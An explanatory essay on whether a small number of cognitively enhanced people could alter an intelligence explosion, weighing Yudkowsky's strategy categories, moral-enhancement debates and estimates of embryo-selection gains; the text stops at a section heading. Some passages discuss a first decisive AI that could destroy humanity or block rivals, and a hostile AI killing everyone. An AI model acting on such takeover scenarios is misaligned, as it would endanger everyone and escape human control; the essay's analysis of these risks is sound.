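# Could a small number of people who alter their minds change the course of an intelligence explosion?

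## The question and the background it needs

An intelligence explosion, also called the singularity, is a period in which minds produce more capable minds, which do the same in turn, so that ability rises very fast. Most people who expect one think it will start with artificial intelligence (AI). Some writers think that enhanced humans could also play a part. Enhancement means any deliberate change to a person's brain, genes or mental equipment that alters how well they think or what they are motivated to do. The methods range from embryo selection to brain implants.

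Suppose one person in ten thousand became far more capable and everyone else stayed the same. In a world of eight billion, that would be 800,000 people. If each of them gained 30 IQ points, the population mean would rise by only 0.003 points. In its simplest form, the dispute is whether the arrival of superhuman AI would go differently because of these people.

People who answer yes tend to think that the course of an intelligence explosion will depend on a few hard ideas that few people can come up with. This is the view on the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues superhuman AI would kill everyone. One page, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, calls enhancing human intelligence the most promising of several paths for a world that has already shut down AI development. Another, *Enhancing Human Minds for the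 Alignment Problem*, says that enhanced researchers who cannot work out how to make AI pursue what people intend might still design better treaties and institutions.

People who answer no give two unrelated reasons. Some say that companies, governments and markets produce AI, and that even a very clever small group cannot redirect them all, so nothing changes until most people are enhanced. Others say that enhanced children need decades to grow up, and AI may not take that long. The companion site's proposal assumes a shutdown first, so it assumes the time that this second group thinks nobody will have.

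### Good's argument and Vinge's second route

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. By "ultraintelligent" Good meant far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it, and thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the 20th century.

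That date passed, which does not refute the argument, but the argument gives no rate of improvement. Even if a machine can design a better one, the new machine could be much better or only slightly better, and the work could take any length of time. A simple model of the rate is dA/dt = c·A^k, where A is ability, c is a constant, and k measures how far each gain in ability speeds up the next, after allowing for the next gain being harder. If k is 1, growth is exponential. If k is above 1, ability in the model reaches infinity at a finite date. If k is below 1, growth is slower than exponential and there is no explosion in the usual sense.

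The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth could stay fast for long enough to produce an intelligence explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he points out that even a quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and that most models of an explosion assume faster growth. A common finding, however, is that good ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold, and the capacity of computer chips kept doubling only because of enormous increases in labour and money.

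This example seems open to two readings. The doubling continued because more researchers arrived, and an intelligence explosion by definition supplies its own researchers. The same figures are less encouraging for a small enhanced group. If progress depends on ever more effort, 800,000 people add little unless their ability matters much more than their number.

Good wrote about machines, but the same loop applies to any mind that can improve minds. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made this explicit in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), where he listed four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so along with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He expected this to happen between 2005 and 2030.

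Vinge grouped the human routes under the name intelligence amplification and thought them very likely much easier than pure AI, since the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. Most of the projects Vinge proposed involve computing, such as human and computer teams at chess tournaments, software for group work, and the internet as a joint tool of people and machines. The essay gives biology far less space, so it is weaker support for genetic or surgical enhancement than its reputation suggests. By Vinge's own account, some of what the essay hoped for already existed in 1993, when a person with a good workstation could max out any written intelligence test.

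Vinge was divided on whether people could steer the outcome. Vinge thought each step in automation brings such a large competitive advantage that a ban only ensures someone else gets there first. But people start the process, and small causes can have very large effects, so Vinge also thought early choices might make the outcome less hostile. Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be the safer approach, but ended up unsure. One informal reviewer had remarked that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite".

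### "Most of humanity won't take part"

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to each. Two weeks of open debate followed on a mailing list.

In a short comment reproduced in *Singularity* (Nielsen, 1998), the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford predicted that "most of humanity won't take part". He thought a small segment might take off beyond view, but he expected a "resistive term" of ordinary friction, such as glitches, power failures and lost support. Those who left would still need food, and they would need protection from the people they had left behind, whose envy he regarded as eternal. To command physical power, they would have to deal with everyone else.

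Benford's comment supports only half of the view that a few people can change everything, though it is sometimes read as an early version of that view. Benford grants that a few people could go ahead alone, but denies that this would much affect the bulk of humanity, who would barely notice. Vinge disagreed only in thinking that the transcended would probably soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on the rest. Nielsen found the friction argument weak, because an interruption may be temporary and a superintelligence might find a way around it. But Nielsen found the comment useful for separating the time an individual needs to change from the time a large group needs, since each requires its own argument.

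Three other contributors made arguments that bear on the one-in-ten-thousand case. The philosopher Max More argued that the speed of change depends on how many superintelligences there are and how much they outperform people. One or a few would hardly speed up the world's progress, he argued, because they would need money, experiments and other people's cooperation. Anders Sandberg, a writer on the future of technology, asked how small a group could be and still keep developing technology indefinitely without outside help. He guessed somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. The 800,000 people in this case would be about the population of Bhutan, at the bottom of that range. Hanson himself objected on economic grounds that smarter workers make some kinds of production cheaper, which gives a one-time jump in output but no lasting rise in the growth rate.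 He noted that average IQ scores had climbed for most of a century without any sign that the gains were producing further gains.

This was all informed guesswork, and the commenters were mostly picturing minds well beyond any human. A person with an extra 30 or 60 IQ points would be far less capable than that. If More is right that a few superintelligences would change little, a few clever humans would change less, at least where the obstacle is money or cooperation. More's argument is much weaker where the obstacle is a missing idea.

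### Ability, motivation and values

A person can alter at least three things about their mind: what they can work out (ability), what they are driven to work on and how hard (motivation), and what they care about (values). Any one of these can change without the others. Someone who becomes far abler may have no interest in AI, or may build it faster. Someone whose ability stays the same but who becomes willing to spend ten years on a tedious safety problem also changes what research gets done.

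Writers on the intelligence explosion deal almost entirely with ability, while academic ethics is more mixed. In academic ethics, "enhancement" usually means a biomedical intervention that improves human form or functioning beyond what health requires, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015). This definition leaves out software and training. *Enhancement, Biomedical* (Douglas, 2013) reported that most attention went to longer life, better mood and stronger cognition. But *Discussions on Human Enhancement Meet Science* (Żuradzki, Bystranowski and Dranseika, 2025) used an algorithm to sort 19,488 papers from seven bioethics journals by topic, and found that the papers most typical of the enhancement topic concerned moral enhancement, meaning attempts to make people behave better.

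Standard definitions of cognitive enhancement include task motivation alongside attention and memory, but Pavarini, McKeown and Singh (2018), in *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou*, found little ethical work on it. They cite a randomized trial in which healthy people given modafinil, a wakefulness drug, reported more motivation for the task, but they caution that researchers still dispute whether such drugs enhance anything.

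Pavarini and colleagues think ability and values are closely entangled in practice, since a longer attention span, for example, can improve moral behaviour. The blogger tsvibt (2025), who works on human intelligence amplification, goes further in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, arguing that judgement and wisdom are difficult cognitive tasks and that even values rest on understanding, so more brainpower should help with all of them. That is plausible as a tendency but a poor guarantee about any particular 800,000 people, and tsvibt concedes that very smart people can talk themselves into false beliefs. tsvibt also warns that if only a small portion of people have access to an empowering technology, a morally deviant minority might capture it, or those with access might start to deviate.

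### Standard deviations, rarity and IQ

Claims about "far abler" people need a unit, usually the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely a trait is spread around its average. On IQ tests the average is 100 and one SD is 15 points, so a score of 130 is 2 SD above average, or +2 SD. If scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the number of SDs between a score and the average also determines how rare that score is.

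| Level | IQ | Share of people above it | Expected number among 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 SD | 115 | 1 in 6 | 1.3 billion |
| +2 SD | 130 | 1 in 44 | 180 million |
| +3 SD | 145 | 1 in 740 | 11 million |
| +4 SD | 160 | 1 in 30,000 | 250,000 |
| +5 SD | 175 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,300 |
| +6 SD | 190 | 1 in a billion | 8 |

Each additional SD in the table makes a person rarer by a larger factor. Going from +2 to +3 SD makes them about 17 times rarer, and going from +5 to +6 makes them about 290 times rarer. The effect of a given gain on rarity therefore depends on where a person starts. A gain of 2 SD would bring an average person to a level that one person in 44 reaches, so the world already has plenty of such people. The same gain would bring someone at +3 SD to a level that only one in 3.5 million reaches.

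An IQ score shows how a person ranks against others of the same age. Test-makers give a sample of people a set of tasks (reasoning, vocabulary, short-term memory, speed), rank the results within each age group, and convert the ranks into scores that follow a bell curve. A single number is informative because people who do well on one kind of task tend to do well on the others. But like finishing positions in a race, the scores give the order and not the distances between people. We therefore can't infer from them whether a person at +6 SD would solve problems twice as fast as one at +4 SD, or solve problems that the other never could.

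Estimates for the top of the scale are also mostly extrapolated. A sample of 2,000 people should contain two or three above +3 SD and, almost certainly, nobody above +4. Figures such as one in a billion come from the formula for the normal curve, and real populations may have more or fewer people at the extremes than the formula implies.

The tests were also not designed to measure persistence, taste in choosing problems, willingness to drop a favourite theory, skill at persuading others, motivation or values. So "+5 SD" describes only one of the three ways of altering a mind, and only by rank.

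### The steps of the judgement

Whether a small enhanced group would matter depends on seven things. It helps to take them in order, because people who disagree about the conclusion often first disagree at different steps.

1. Outcome. Speeding AI up, slowing it down and making it safe are different feats. Some call for a local strategy, which works if one small, capable group carries it out. Others call for a majoritarian strategy, which fails unless most people, or most of those in power, go along.
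2. Size. How much could enhancement raise a person's ability? A gain of about 2 SD or more counts as strong enhancement.
3. Number. How many exceptional thinkers result depends on the gain, on who receives it, and on adoption, the share of people or births in which the enhancement is used.
4. Few versus many. Extra geniuses matter most if AI research contains threshold problems, which only people above some level of ability can solve, however many others work on them. The history of science offers evidence on both sides.
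5. Self-multiplication. Good's loop might run through people, if the enhanced could enhance others further or copy themselves.
6. Timing. Enhanced people have to arrive while human thinking still accounts for a good part of research, and before artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches or exceeds humans across nearly all intellectual work.
7. Direction. The added ability could go into capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able, or into alignment research, which tries to make them pursue what people intend. A large effect could therefore be a harmful one.

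## Which outcomes a few people can bring about and which need many

People may agree on how enhanced researchers would think and work but disagree about whether a small group of them could matter, often because they have different outcomes in mind. Building the first self-improving AI might take one capable team, while a worldwide ban on building it would take governments, companies and probably voters.

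### Everyone, a majority, or one group

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) sorted strategies for reducing large risks by how many people have to cooperate.

A unanimous strategy fails if one person or small group defects. Yudkowsky thought such strategies were unworkable and complained that people keep proposing them. A majoritarian strategy needs the support of most of a large existing group, such as a legislature, a country's voters or the member states of the UN. He thought this sometimes works for people who have decades to work on it, but warned that history books focus on the movements that had an impact and leave out the many that had none. A local strategy needs enough will, talent and money in one place to do a particular task. He wrote that raising a hundred million dollars is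 hard, but far easier than pushing through a global political change.

Yudkowsky argued that the nature of AI determines which kind of strategy could work, and that people don't get to choose. A majoritarian strategy for AI rests on two assumptions:

- A majority of friendly AIs, meaning AIs that reliably act for people's good, can protect everyone from a minority of unfriendly ones.
- The first AI cannot do catastrophic damage by itself.

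The world would then resemble the one before nuclear and biological weapons, when defectors could do harm but not end civilisation. Researchers could copy each other's successes, and laws could require them to publish their safety methods. Some AIs would still turn out badly, but humanity would survive them.

Yudkowsky doubted that AI would be like this. He expected sharp jumps in ability, which could give a decisive lead to whichever AI first crossed some threshold. His example was the point at which each self-improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement. If the average is 0.9994, one improvement produces about 1,700 in total before the process dies out. If it is 1.0006, the expected total has no limit. If the first AI past such a threshold could either destroy humanity or prevent any later AI from doing so, the task becomes local, because someone needs to get it right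 only once. But they have to succeed on the first attempt, and before anyone less careful finishes.

He also described a case in which one hostile AI could destroy everyone despite the friendly ones, and no AI could stop people from building more AIs. Every developer would then have to make its AIs friendly, indefinitely. He compared this to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up.

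Economists sort public goods in a similar way, which Vision of Earth's *Cooperate or perish* applies to global risks. One country can deflect an asteroid for everyone (a "best-shot" good). Limiting greenhouse gases depends on the sum of what many countries do, and preventing a biological weapons disaster could depend on the least careful country. These match Yudkowsky's categories fairly well, except that a partial cut in emissions still does some good, unlike a bill that gets 49% of the votes.

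Near the end of the chapter, Yudkowsky argued that, in general, a small group can speed up a desirable technology, slowing down a dangerous one takes a majority, and halting one tends to require unanimity. This rule is a good first guess for most of the outcomes below, though it needs some correction.

### Starting an intelligence explosion

If Good's argument is right, one group with the right machine is enough to start an intelligence explosion. But a few enhanced people might not affect whether one starts, because several companies are already trying to build such a machine. If one of them would succeed anyway, an enhanced group that got there first would change only when the explosion happened and perhaps who was in charge.

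Enhanced people would decide whether an intelligence explosion happens at all only in narrower cases. For example, it might depend on an idea that nobody else would find, or governments might have stopped open development while a small group continued in secret. Yudkowsky had a similar worry. When he asked how much damage an evil augmented human could do, he first wondered whether such a person would be creative enough to build a self-improving AI.

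That was easier to imagine in 2008, when nobody knew how much computing power advanced AI would take. The leading systems now need huge data centres, so an enhanced person working alone would need an idea that also made such systems much cheaper. Good's loop might start with one machine, but thousands of people currently supply that machine's parts, electricity and funding.

### Bringing it forward, and who counts as "the many"

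A small group could seemingly bring the explosion forward on its own, since nobody needs permission from a majority to do research faster. Its effect on research depends on its share of the people who do the relevant work. The usual objection is that 800,000 enhanced people are only 0.01% of humanity, but that percentage would be relevant to a referendum.

The number of frontier AI researchers depends heavily on the definition, for example on whether it includes the engineers who run the data centres or only the people who design and train the leading models. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 frontier AI researchers and that a separate field of alignment research has 1,000. Either assumption could be several times too high or too low.

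If enhanced people went into frontier AI at the same rate as everyone else, one in 800,000 would do so, and the whole group would supply a single researcher. The table shows what happens at higher rates.

| Share of the 800,000 who join a field | Number who join | Their share of frontier AI research | Their share of alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 80 | 0.8% | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 800 | 7% | 44% |
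| 1 in 100 | 8,000 | 44% | 89% |

The rows differ only in career choice, which depends more on motivation and values than on ability. An even smaller programme could matter if it recruited people who went into alignment research. A thousand enhanced people would make up half of that field, though only one in eight million people worldwide.

The table shows shares of people, not of output. Companies have limited jobs and computing power, so new arrivals may displace other researchers, and the gain would then be only the difference between the two. The same arithmetic applies to ordinary recruitment, so an enhanced minority has to offer something that recruiters can't already find. About 180 million people already have an IQ above 130, and hardly any of them work on AI. Yudkowsky argued that the time and effort needed for enhancement within the existing human range might do more good if used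 to find an extremely smart living person and set them to work on the problem.

### Solving alignment

A method for making AI pursue what people intend seems to be a best-shot good, because once one group has found it, others can copy it. This may be why people propose small programmes to produce exceptional thinkers who could work on the problem. An online discussion, *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, quotes a suggestion to use cloning or embryo selection to increase the number of people with an IQ of at least 180, roughly the level of the mathematician John von Neumann. If IQ follows the bell curve that far out, the world has about 400 such people, and a programme that produced 400 more would double their number.

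Yudkowsky preferred a few suitable people to many. He argued that everyone would be much safer if large amounts of money and large numbers of researchers could solve the problem, but he expected a sudden large increase in funding would mostly lead scientists to reword their grant applications. He wrote this when the field barely existed, so it is weaker evidence about a field with established research problems.

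Finding a method, though, doesn't ensure that developers will use it. If it adds 30% to the cost of training an AI, or makes the AI a little less useful, each developer has a reason to skip it. And if one careless developer can cause a catastrophe, safety requires all of them to cooperate, not just a small group. A small group could avoid this problem if its method added no expense and left the AI just as useful, or if it built the first decisive AI itself. Otherwise, it would need a majority to pass laws requiring the method.

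The group would also have to convince other people that its method works. Yudkowsky described an easy version of the local strategy, in which one friendly AI, helped by human institutions, is enough to hold off the rest. But those institutions would have to be able to tell friendly AIs from unfriendly ones. If only people at +5 SD can follow the reasoning, everyone else has to take it on trust, and a rival group with a wrong answer could sound just as convincing.

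### Halting or regulating AI

Under Yudkowsky's rule, a halt to AI needs everyone's cooperation, yet the book he co-wrote in 2025 calls for a halt. I think the rule was too strict, because unanimity is necessary only if anyone could defect and succeed. As long as the most advanced AI requires large data centres and scarce chips, a halt needs agreement among the governments that control them and a way to catch cheats. That is still a majoritarian strategy, which needs many people but not everyone.

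A small group's chance to change the outcome may shrink as AI gets cheaper to build. Yudkowsky joked about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Taken literally, this would mean that a person who gained 30 points could reach the minimum 45 years earlier than they would have otherwise.

The main argument against a small group's influence on regulation is that progress is limited by persuasion and legwork. Someone has to meet legislators, answer their objections, keep a coalition together through several elections, and repeat all this in other countries. A cleverer argument may shorten some of those meetings, but it won't do much to persuade a legislator who distrusts the person making it or whose largest local employer is an AI company.

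Most people now alive will never be enhanced, especially if the method works only on embryos. For decades, nearly all the voters and officials an enhanced minority must persuade will be ordinary adults. If the 800,000 were spread evenly around the world, a country with 50 million voters would have about 5,000 enhanced ones. They could tip a very close vote, but their ballots would count no more than those of any other 5,000 voters.

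This seems truer of votes than of the rest of politics. A handful of diplomats can draft a treaty. One team could invent a way to check what a data centre is computing without exposing its owner's secrets, and governments that already wanted a deal but didn't trust each other might then sign one. Some people also think that recognising the danger takes unusual intelligence, so too little money and labour will go into preventing it unless more people can see the problem. That may be true of the earliest stage, but clever people also go along with the institutions that employ them, and someone who is right early still has to win a budget. A small enhanced group could probably supply a missing part of an agreement that most governments want, but would have much more trouble persuading governments that don't want one.

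### Sharing the benefits

An intelligence explosion that went well could produce enormous wealth, and somebody would have to decide who gets it. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) treats the arrival of superintelligence as a problem for governance and global policy, and sets out considerations that policymakers should give extra weight. If AI improves gradually and many companies own it, the decision is made through taxes, property law and treaties, all of which need broad support.

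If one group controls the first decisive AI, it could make the decision alone, but few people would count that in favour of small groups. People wouldn't mind if one country deflected an asteroid by itself, but they would object to a small group dividing the world's wealth, even generously, largely because so few people had decided. Whether the group was enhanced would make little difference to anyone left out, except that a more capable group might be harder to remove.

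### Why one person may be enough for a catastrophe

The outcomes so far take a lot of work, and destruction often takes much less. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu base an argument about enhancement on this difference. They point out that most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many, because those people would have to be in danger first. A life also depends on countless conditions, and removing any one of them ends it, whereas a rescue secures only one of them for a while. Eradicating smallpox took a ten-year programme that had to reach every country, and they think that people who released the virus in major airports could kill as many people as the programme saved, much faster.

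Persson and Savulescu call the extreme case Ultimate Harm, an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever, but nobody can guarantee worthwhile life forever. Persson and Savulescu expect that perhaps millions of people will gain the power to destroy life on Earth this century, and they include AI among the possible means. Cognitive enhancement makes this worse in one respect, because it speeds up the science that gives more people this power.

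Persson and Savulescu's remedy is moral enhancement by biological means, which *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced* (2017) defines as strengthening altruism and a sense of justice. It would have to reach nearly everyone. If one person in a million would use a world-ending weapon if they had one, that is 8,000 people. A perfect treatment given to a random 99% of humanity would still leave 80 of them, and more if dangerous people were likelier to refuse it. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* (Gibson, 2020) quotes Persson and Savulescu's 2008 conclusion that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory, like education or fluoride in the water, because those who most need it are least inclined to take it. Gibson adds that their more recent work has moved away from this position.

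The risk is lower if only a small group can do the damage. The chance that at least one of N people has such aims is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance for each person. With p at one in a million, it is 55% for a group of 800,000 and 0.1% for a group of 1,000. So a small programme is much safer in this respect, and screening or moral enhancement would need to cover only its members. But this holds only if outsiders can't use what the group invents. Persson and Savulescu are mostly worried about knowledge that spreads, and an enhanced researcher with excellent motives could still publish something that 8,000 other people would misuse.

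#### Replies about the danger

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), the philosopher John Harris rejected most of this. He called Persson and Savulescu's pessimism about cognitive enhancement close to paranoia and argued that moral enhancement must consist largely of cognitive enhancement. He also pointed out that if a madman can destroy the world in an instant, a good person can save it just as quickly by killing him. Persson and Savulescu answer that killing one attacker does not stop the next. They are right, but far more people want to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one, and cognitive enhancement would help those people too. The asymmetry between causing harm and preventing it is most worrying for weapons that leave no time for a defence.

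In *Too Smart for Our Own Good*, a column on the Oxford Martin School's website, the science journalist Ronald Bailey notes that England's murder rate fell from 24 per 100,000 people in 1300 to 0.6 in recent times, while Western incomes rose nearly sixtyfold. He adds that Americans gained about 22 IQ points between 1932 and 2002, and that deaths from war declined worldwide around the same time. These trends are good evidence that more capable societies need not be more violent on average. But they are weak evidence about rare violent individuals, and one such person is enough for Persson and Savulescu's argument.

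Bailey also noted that moral enhancement would take major scientific advances. In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese develop a similar objection. They argue that holding back cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement arrives would threaten the development of moral enhancement too. Persson and Savulescu had already denied wanting such a pause. They would let cognitive enhancement speed up science and direct some of that science towards moral enhancement.

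#### Replies about compulsion

Other critics object to forcing the treatment on people. As Gibson recounts, Harris held that there is "no virtue in doing what you must", and the philosopher Vojin Rakić argued that compulsory moral enhancement would take away so much of what makes us human that it would be a form of Ultimate Harm. Rakić would make enhancement voluntary and combine it with compulsory education.

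Persson and Savulescu reply with a dilemma about free will. If people can be free even though causes determine what they do, then an enhanced person who reliably acts on moral reasons is as free as someone who is naturally good. If freedom requires that nothing fully determines our choices, then no treatment can fully determine them either. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, still asked whether a true moral enhancement could deny people the chance to choose for themselves to try to be good. The dilemma also doesn't address the simpler objection that people may not want the state to medicate them, even if they keep their free will.

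Compulsion also has a practical difficulty. *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to be desirable*, a 2014 post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, argues that the moral failings that create the need for enhancement would also defeat it. In every country, unenhanced politicians would have to pass a law requiring enhancement, and unenhanced officials would have to enforce it. This makes universal moral enhancement about as hard as the unanimous strategies that Yudkowsky dismissed.

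There is also no treatment yet to make compulsory. Persson and Savulescu say the research is in its infancy. The hormone oxytocin increases trust and generosity, but perhaps only towards a person's own group. In experiments, people who had taken it were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several others if that person was of a different race from their own.

Gibson tries to avoid compulsory enhancement by comparing bad behaviour to an infection. If people pick up immoral behaviour from each other, enhancing enough of them could protect the rest, as vaccination does. In the simplest model of an epidemic, the share that needs protection is 1 − 1/R, where R is the number of people each case infects. If each wrongdoer influenced 1.5 others, a third of the population would need enhancing, and if each influenced three, two thirds would.

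This could plausibly work for corruption or gang violence, which do seem to spread through contact. It is much less reassuring about Ultimate Harm, because someone can decide to destroy the world without being influenced by the people around them. If a voluntary programme cut the number of willing attackers from 8,000 to 800, it would be a great success by the standards of crime prevention, but any one of the remaining 800 might be enough to cause Ultimate Harm.

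## How much each method could raise a person's ability

No method on sale in 2026 can raise IQ by close to 30 points, the gain that counts as strong enhancement. Embryo selection can probably add 1 to 7 points, depending on how many embryos a couple has and how many of them survive. The methods that might add 30 points or more exist only as laboratory work and calculations. Most of them change embryos, so they could enhance future researchers but not those now working on AI.

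### Drugs, training and better tools

Stimulants such as modafinil and methylphenidate change the brain's chemical signalling. They mainly keep people awake, alert and on task, which helps someone tired or bored more than someone already working well. According to *SRG 4*, a 2014 reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought drugs that improve thinking were probably not very promising. The guide's most hopeful figure is a guess by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen, who would not have been surprised if creatine, a common supplement, gave ordinary people 3 extra IQ points, or a fifth of a standard deviation.

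Evolution gives us a general reason to expect little from a pill. If evolution could have made some change to the human brain but didn't, the change probably did nothing for our ancestors' chances of leaving descendants, or harmed them. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen calls this Algernon's law in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. The law has exceptions. For example, a brain that used more energy would have been a serious handicap when food was scarce, but would hardly matter to people with plenty to eat. So a powerful thinking drug could exist, but its discoverer would have to find a change that evolution missed, or one whose drawbacks no longer matter much.

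People who train on a memory game get much better at it, but little of the improvement carries over to other kinds of thinking. Better tools and methods have done far more, and Benson-Tilsen's examples include the printing press, the search engine and the practice of mathematical proof. Most of these spread easily, so they tend to raise everyone's ability rather than create a far abler minority. Benson-Tilsen also thinks people can't see or describe the core of their own thinking well enough to share or debug it.

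Preventing harm to the brain can raise ability a lot. One commenter on the reading-group guide estimated that falling lead exposure raised American teenagers' IQs by perhaps 5 points between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, and another estimated that treating iodine deficiency adds 3 or 4 points on average. Benson-Tilsen also wants to eliminate lead poisoning, but points out that this won't do much to raise humanity's maximum intelligence.

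### Brain implants

A brain implant uses electrodes to record signals from neurons or to stimulate them. *SRG 4* lists its uses as relieving Parkinson's disease, letting paralysed patients communicate, and controlling robot arms. Neuralink, the best-known company in the field, also began its human trials with paralysed people, who use the implant to control a computer. These successes restore abilities that illness or injury took away. Typing by thought gives a patient a new way to express ideas, but it is no evidence that the same device would help a healthy person have better ideas.

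Bostrom doubted that brain implants would greatly raise a healthy person's ability. The surgery is risky, and healthy people can already move information in and out quickly through their eyes, ears and hands. An implant could offer perfect recall or fast arithmetic, but a phone can provide these too. He also doubted that people could download knowledge from one brain to another, because each brain represents concepts in its own way.

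Benson-Tilsen agrees that connecting a brain to a computer is unpromising, because nobody knows how to write software that does something useful with half-formed thoughts. He has more hope for connecting brain tissue to brain tissue. About half of the human brain is white matter, the long-distance wiring between regions, compared with about a tenth in rodents. This suggests long-distance connections matter for intelligence, and wires might add more of them.

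Current brain implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and Benson-Tilsen thinks a major effect would probably take more than a million. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record. Linking two people's brains might take far fewer connections, but it's unclear how much this would improve on two clever people having a conversation.

### Changing an adult's brain cells

Gene editing in adults would deliver editing molecules to brain cells to change DNA variants associated with lower test scores. Doctors can already edit some genes in living patients, and in 2025 they used customised editing molecules to cure a baby of a potentially lethal disorder, as Carl Zimmer (2026) reported in the *New York Times*. But that treatment corrected a single genetic disorder, while intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects. The molecules would also have to reach a large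 share of the brain's cells.

Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for gene editing in adult brains is a gain of 2 or 3 SD. Many of the relevant genes act while the brain is growing and are inactive by adulthood, when the best years for learning have also passed. Some cells would never receive the edits, and the editors can damage DNA. A gain of 2 SD would still be strong enhancement, and adults could consent to it and start work soon afterwards. However, the upper limit is a judgement that no trial has tested, and Benson-Tilsen describes the figures in the overview's summary table as made up.

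Another idea is to transplant more than 100 million lab-grown neurons into someone's brain. Surgeons have tried smaller transplants as a treatment for brain damage, and clumps of human brain tissue can connect to the brains of mice. But 100 million is only about 0.1% of the neurons a person already has, so any large gain would depend on putting them in exactly the right place.

### Embryo selection

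In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs and usually implant one embryo at a time. For embryo selection, a laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo, reads their DNA and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. The parents then have the embryo with the highest score implanted. Researchers build these scores by searching the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people for variants that are slightly more common in those who do well on tests.

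The gain is the difference between the best-scoring embryo and the average one:

expected gain = E(n) × s

Here E(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, and s is the SD of the predictor among siblings, in IQ points. E(n) is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. It grows slowly because an extra embryo helps only if it scores higher than all the others. The eleventh embryo has a one in eleven chance of doing so, and the hundredth has one in a hundred.

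To find s, let r be the correlation between the score and ability, leaving out whatever the score owes to family background. Across the population, predicted IQs then have an SD of 15r. Half of the genetic variance lies between families and half lies among siblings, so the SD among siblings is smaller by a factor of √2:

s = 15r/√2 ≈ 10.6r

The strongest commercial scores now have an r of about 0.45, after a correction for the unreliability of short IQ tests. They therefore explain about 20% of the variance in ability, and s is about 4.75 points. Choosing the better of two embryos gains 0.56 × 4.75 = 2.7 points, the best of ten gains 7.3, and the best of a hundred gains 11.9. Without the correction, the gain from choosing among ten embryos would be 5.8 points.

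The correction seems reasonable, because genes affect a person's ability and not their luck on one short test. But the company behind one of the strongest scores treats its method as a trade secret, so outsiders can't check how well the score predicts.

#### Why published estimates differ

Estimates of the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos range from about 3 to 11.5 points, mainly because the assumed predictors differ. The table applies the formula to each.

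| Predictor | Variance explained | s | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published score from 2019 | 4.3% | 2.2 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| Strong commercial score in 2026 | 20% | 4.75 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| Perfect score for common variants | 33% | 6.1 | 3.4 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| Score assumed by Shulman and Bostrom | 50% | 7.5 | 4.2 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) give the lowest estimate, in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*. They built a polygenic score from the data of about 235,000 people and tested it on embryos simulated by randomly pairing the genomes of young Greek men. Selecting the best of ten embryos gained about 3 points, and selecting the best of five gained about 2.5, close to what the formula gives.

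The highest estimate, 11.5 IQ points, comes from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They simulated ten million couples and assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points among embryos, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their results. This amounts to assuming a predictor that explains half of all variance in IQ. No such predictor existed in 2014, when genetic data could predict only 1 or 2% of the variance, so the estimate describes what a mature technology might do.

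Gwern Branwen's figure of 9 points is also a ceiling, because he assumed perfect knowledge of the common variants, which explain at least 33% of the variance in test scores. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, where the figure appears, analyzes the technology of 2016 and 2017. Gwern thought better tests might raise the 33% to 44%, which would make the gain nearly 11 points. Selecting with the genetic scores available in 2016 would have gained about 3 points. So Gwern hardly disagrees with Shulman and Bostrom about selection itself. Their numbers differ because common variants carry only part of the genetic influence on intelligence.

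Better predictors have narrowed the gap since then, but even with them, simple selection can't produce strong enhancement. With the 2026 score, a gain of 30 points would require an embryo 6.3 SD above its siblings' average, and about one embryo in seven billion is that high. Even with Shulman and Bostrom's predictor, only about one embryo in 30,000 would gain 30 points.

#### What reduces the gain

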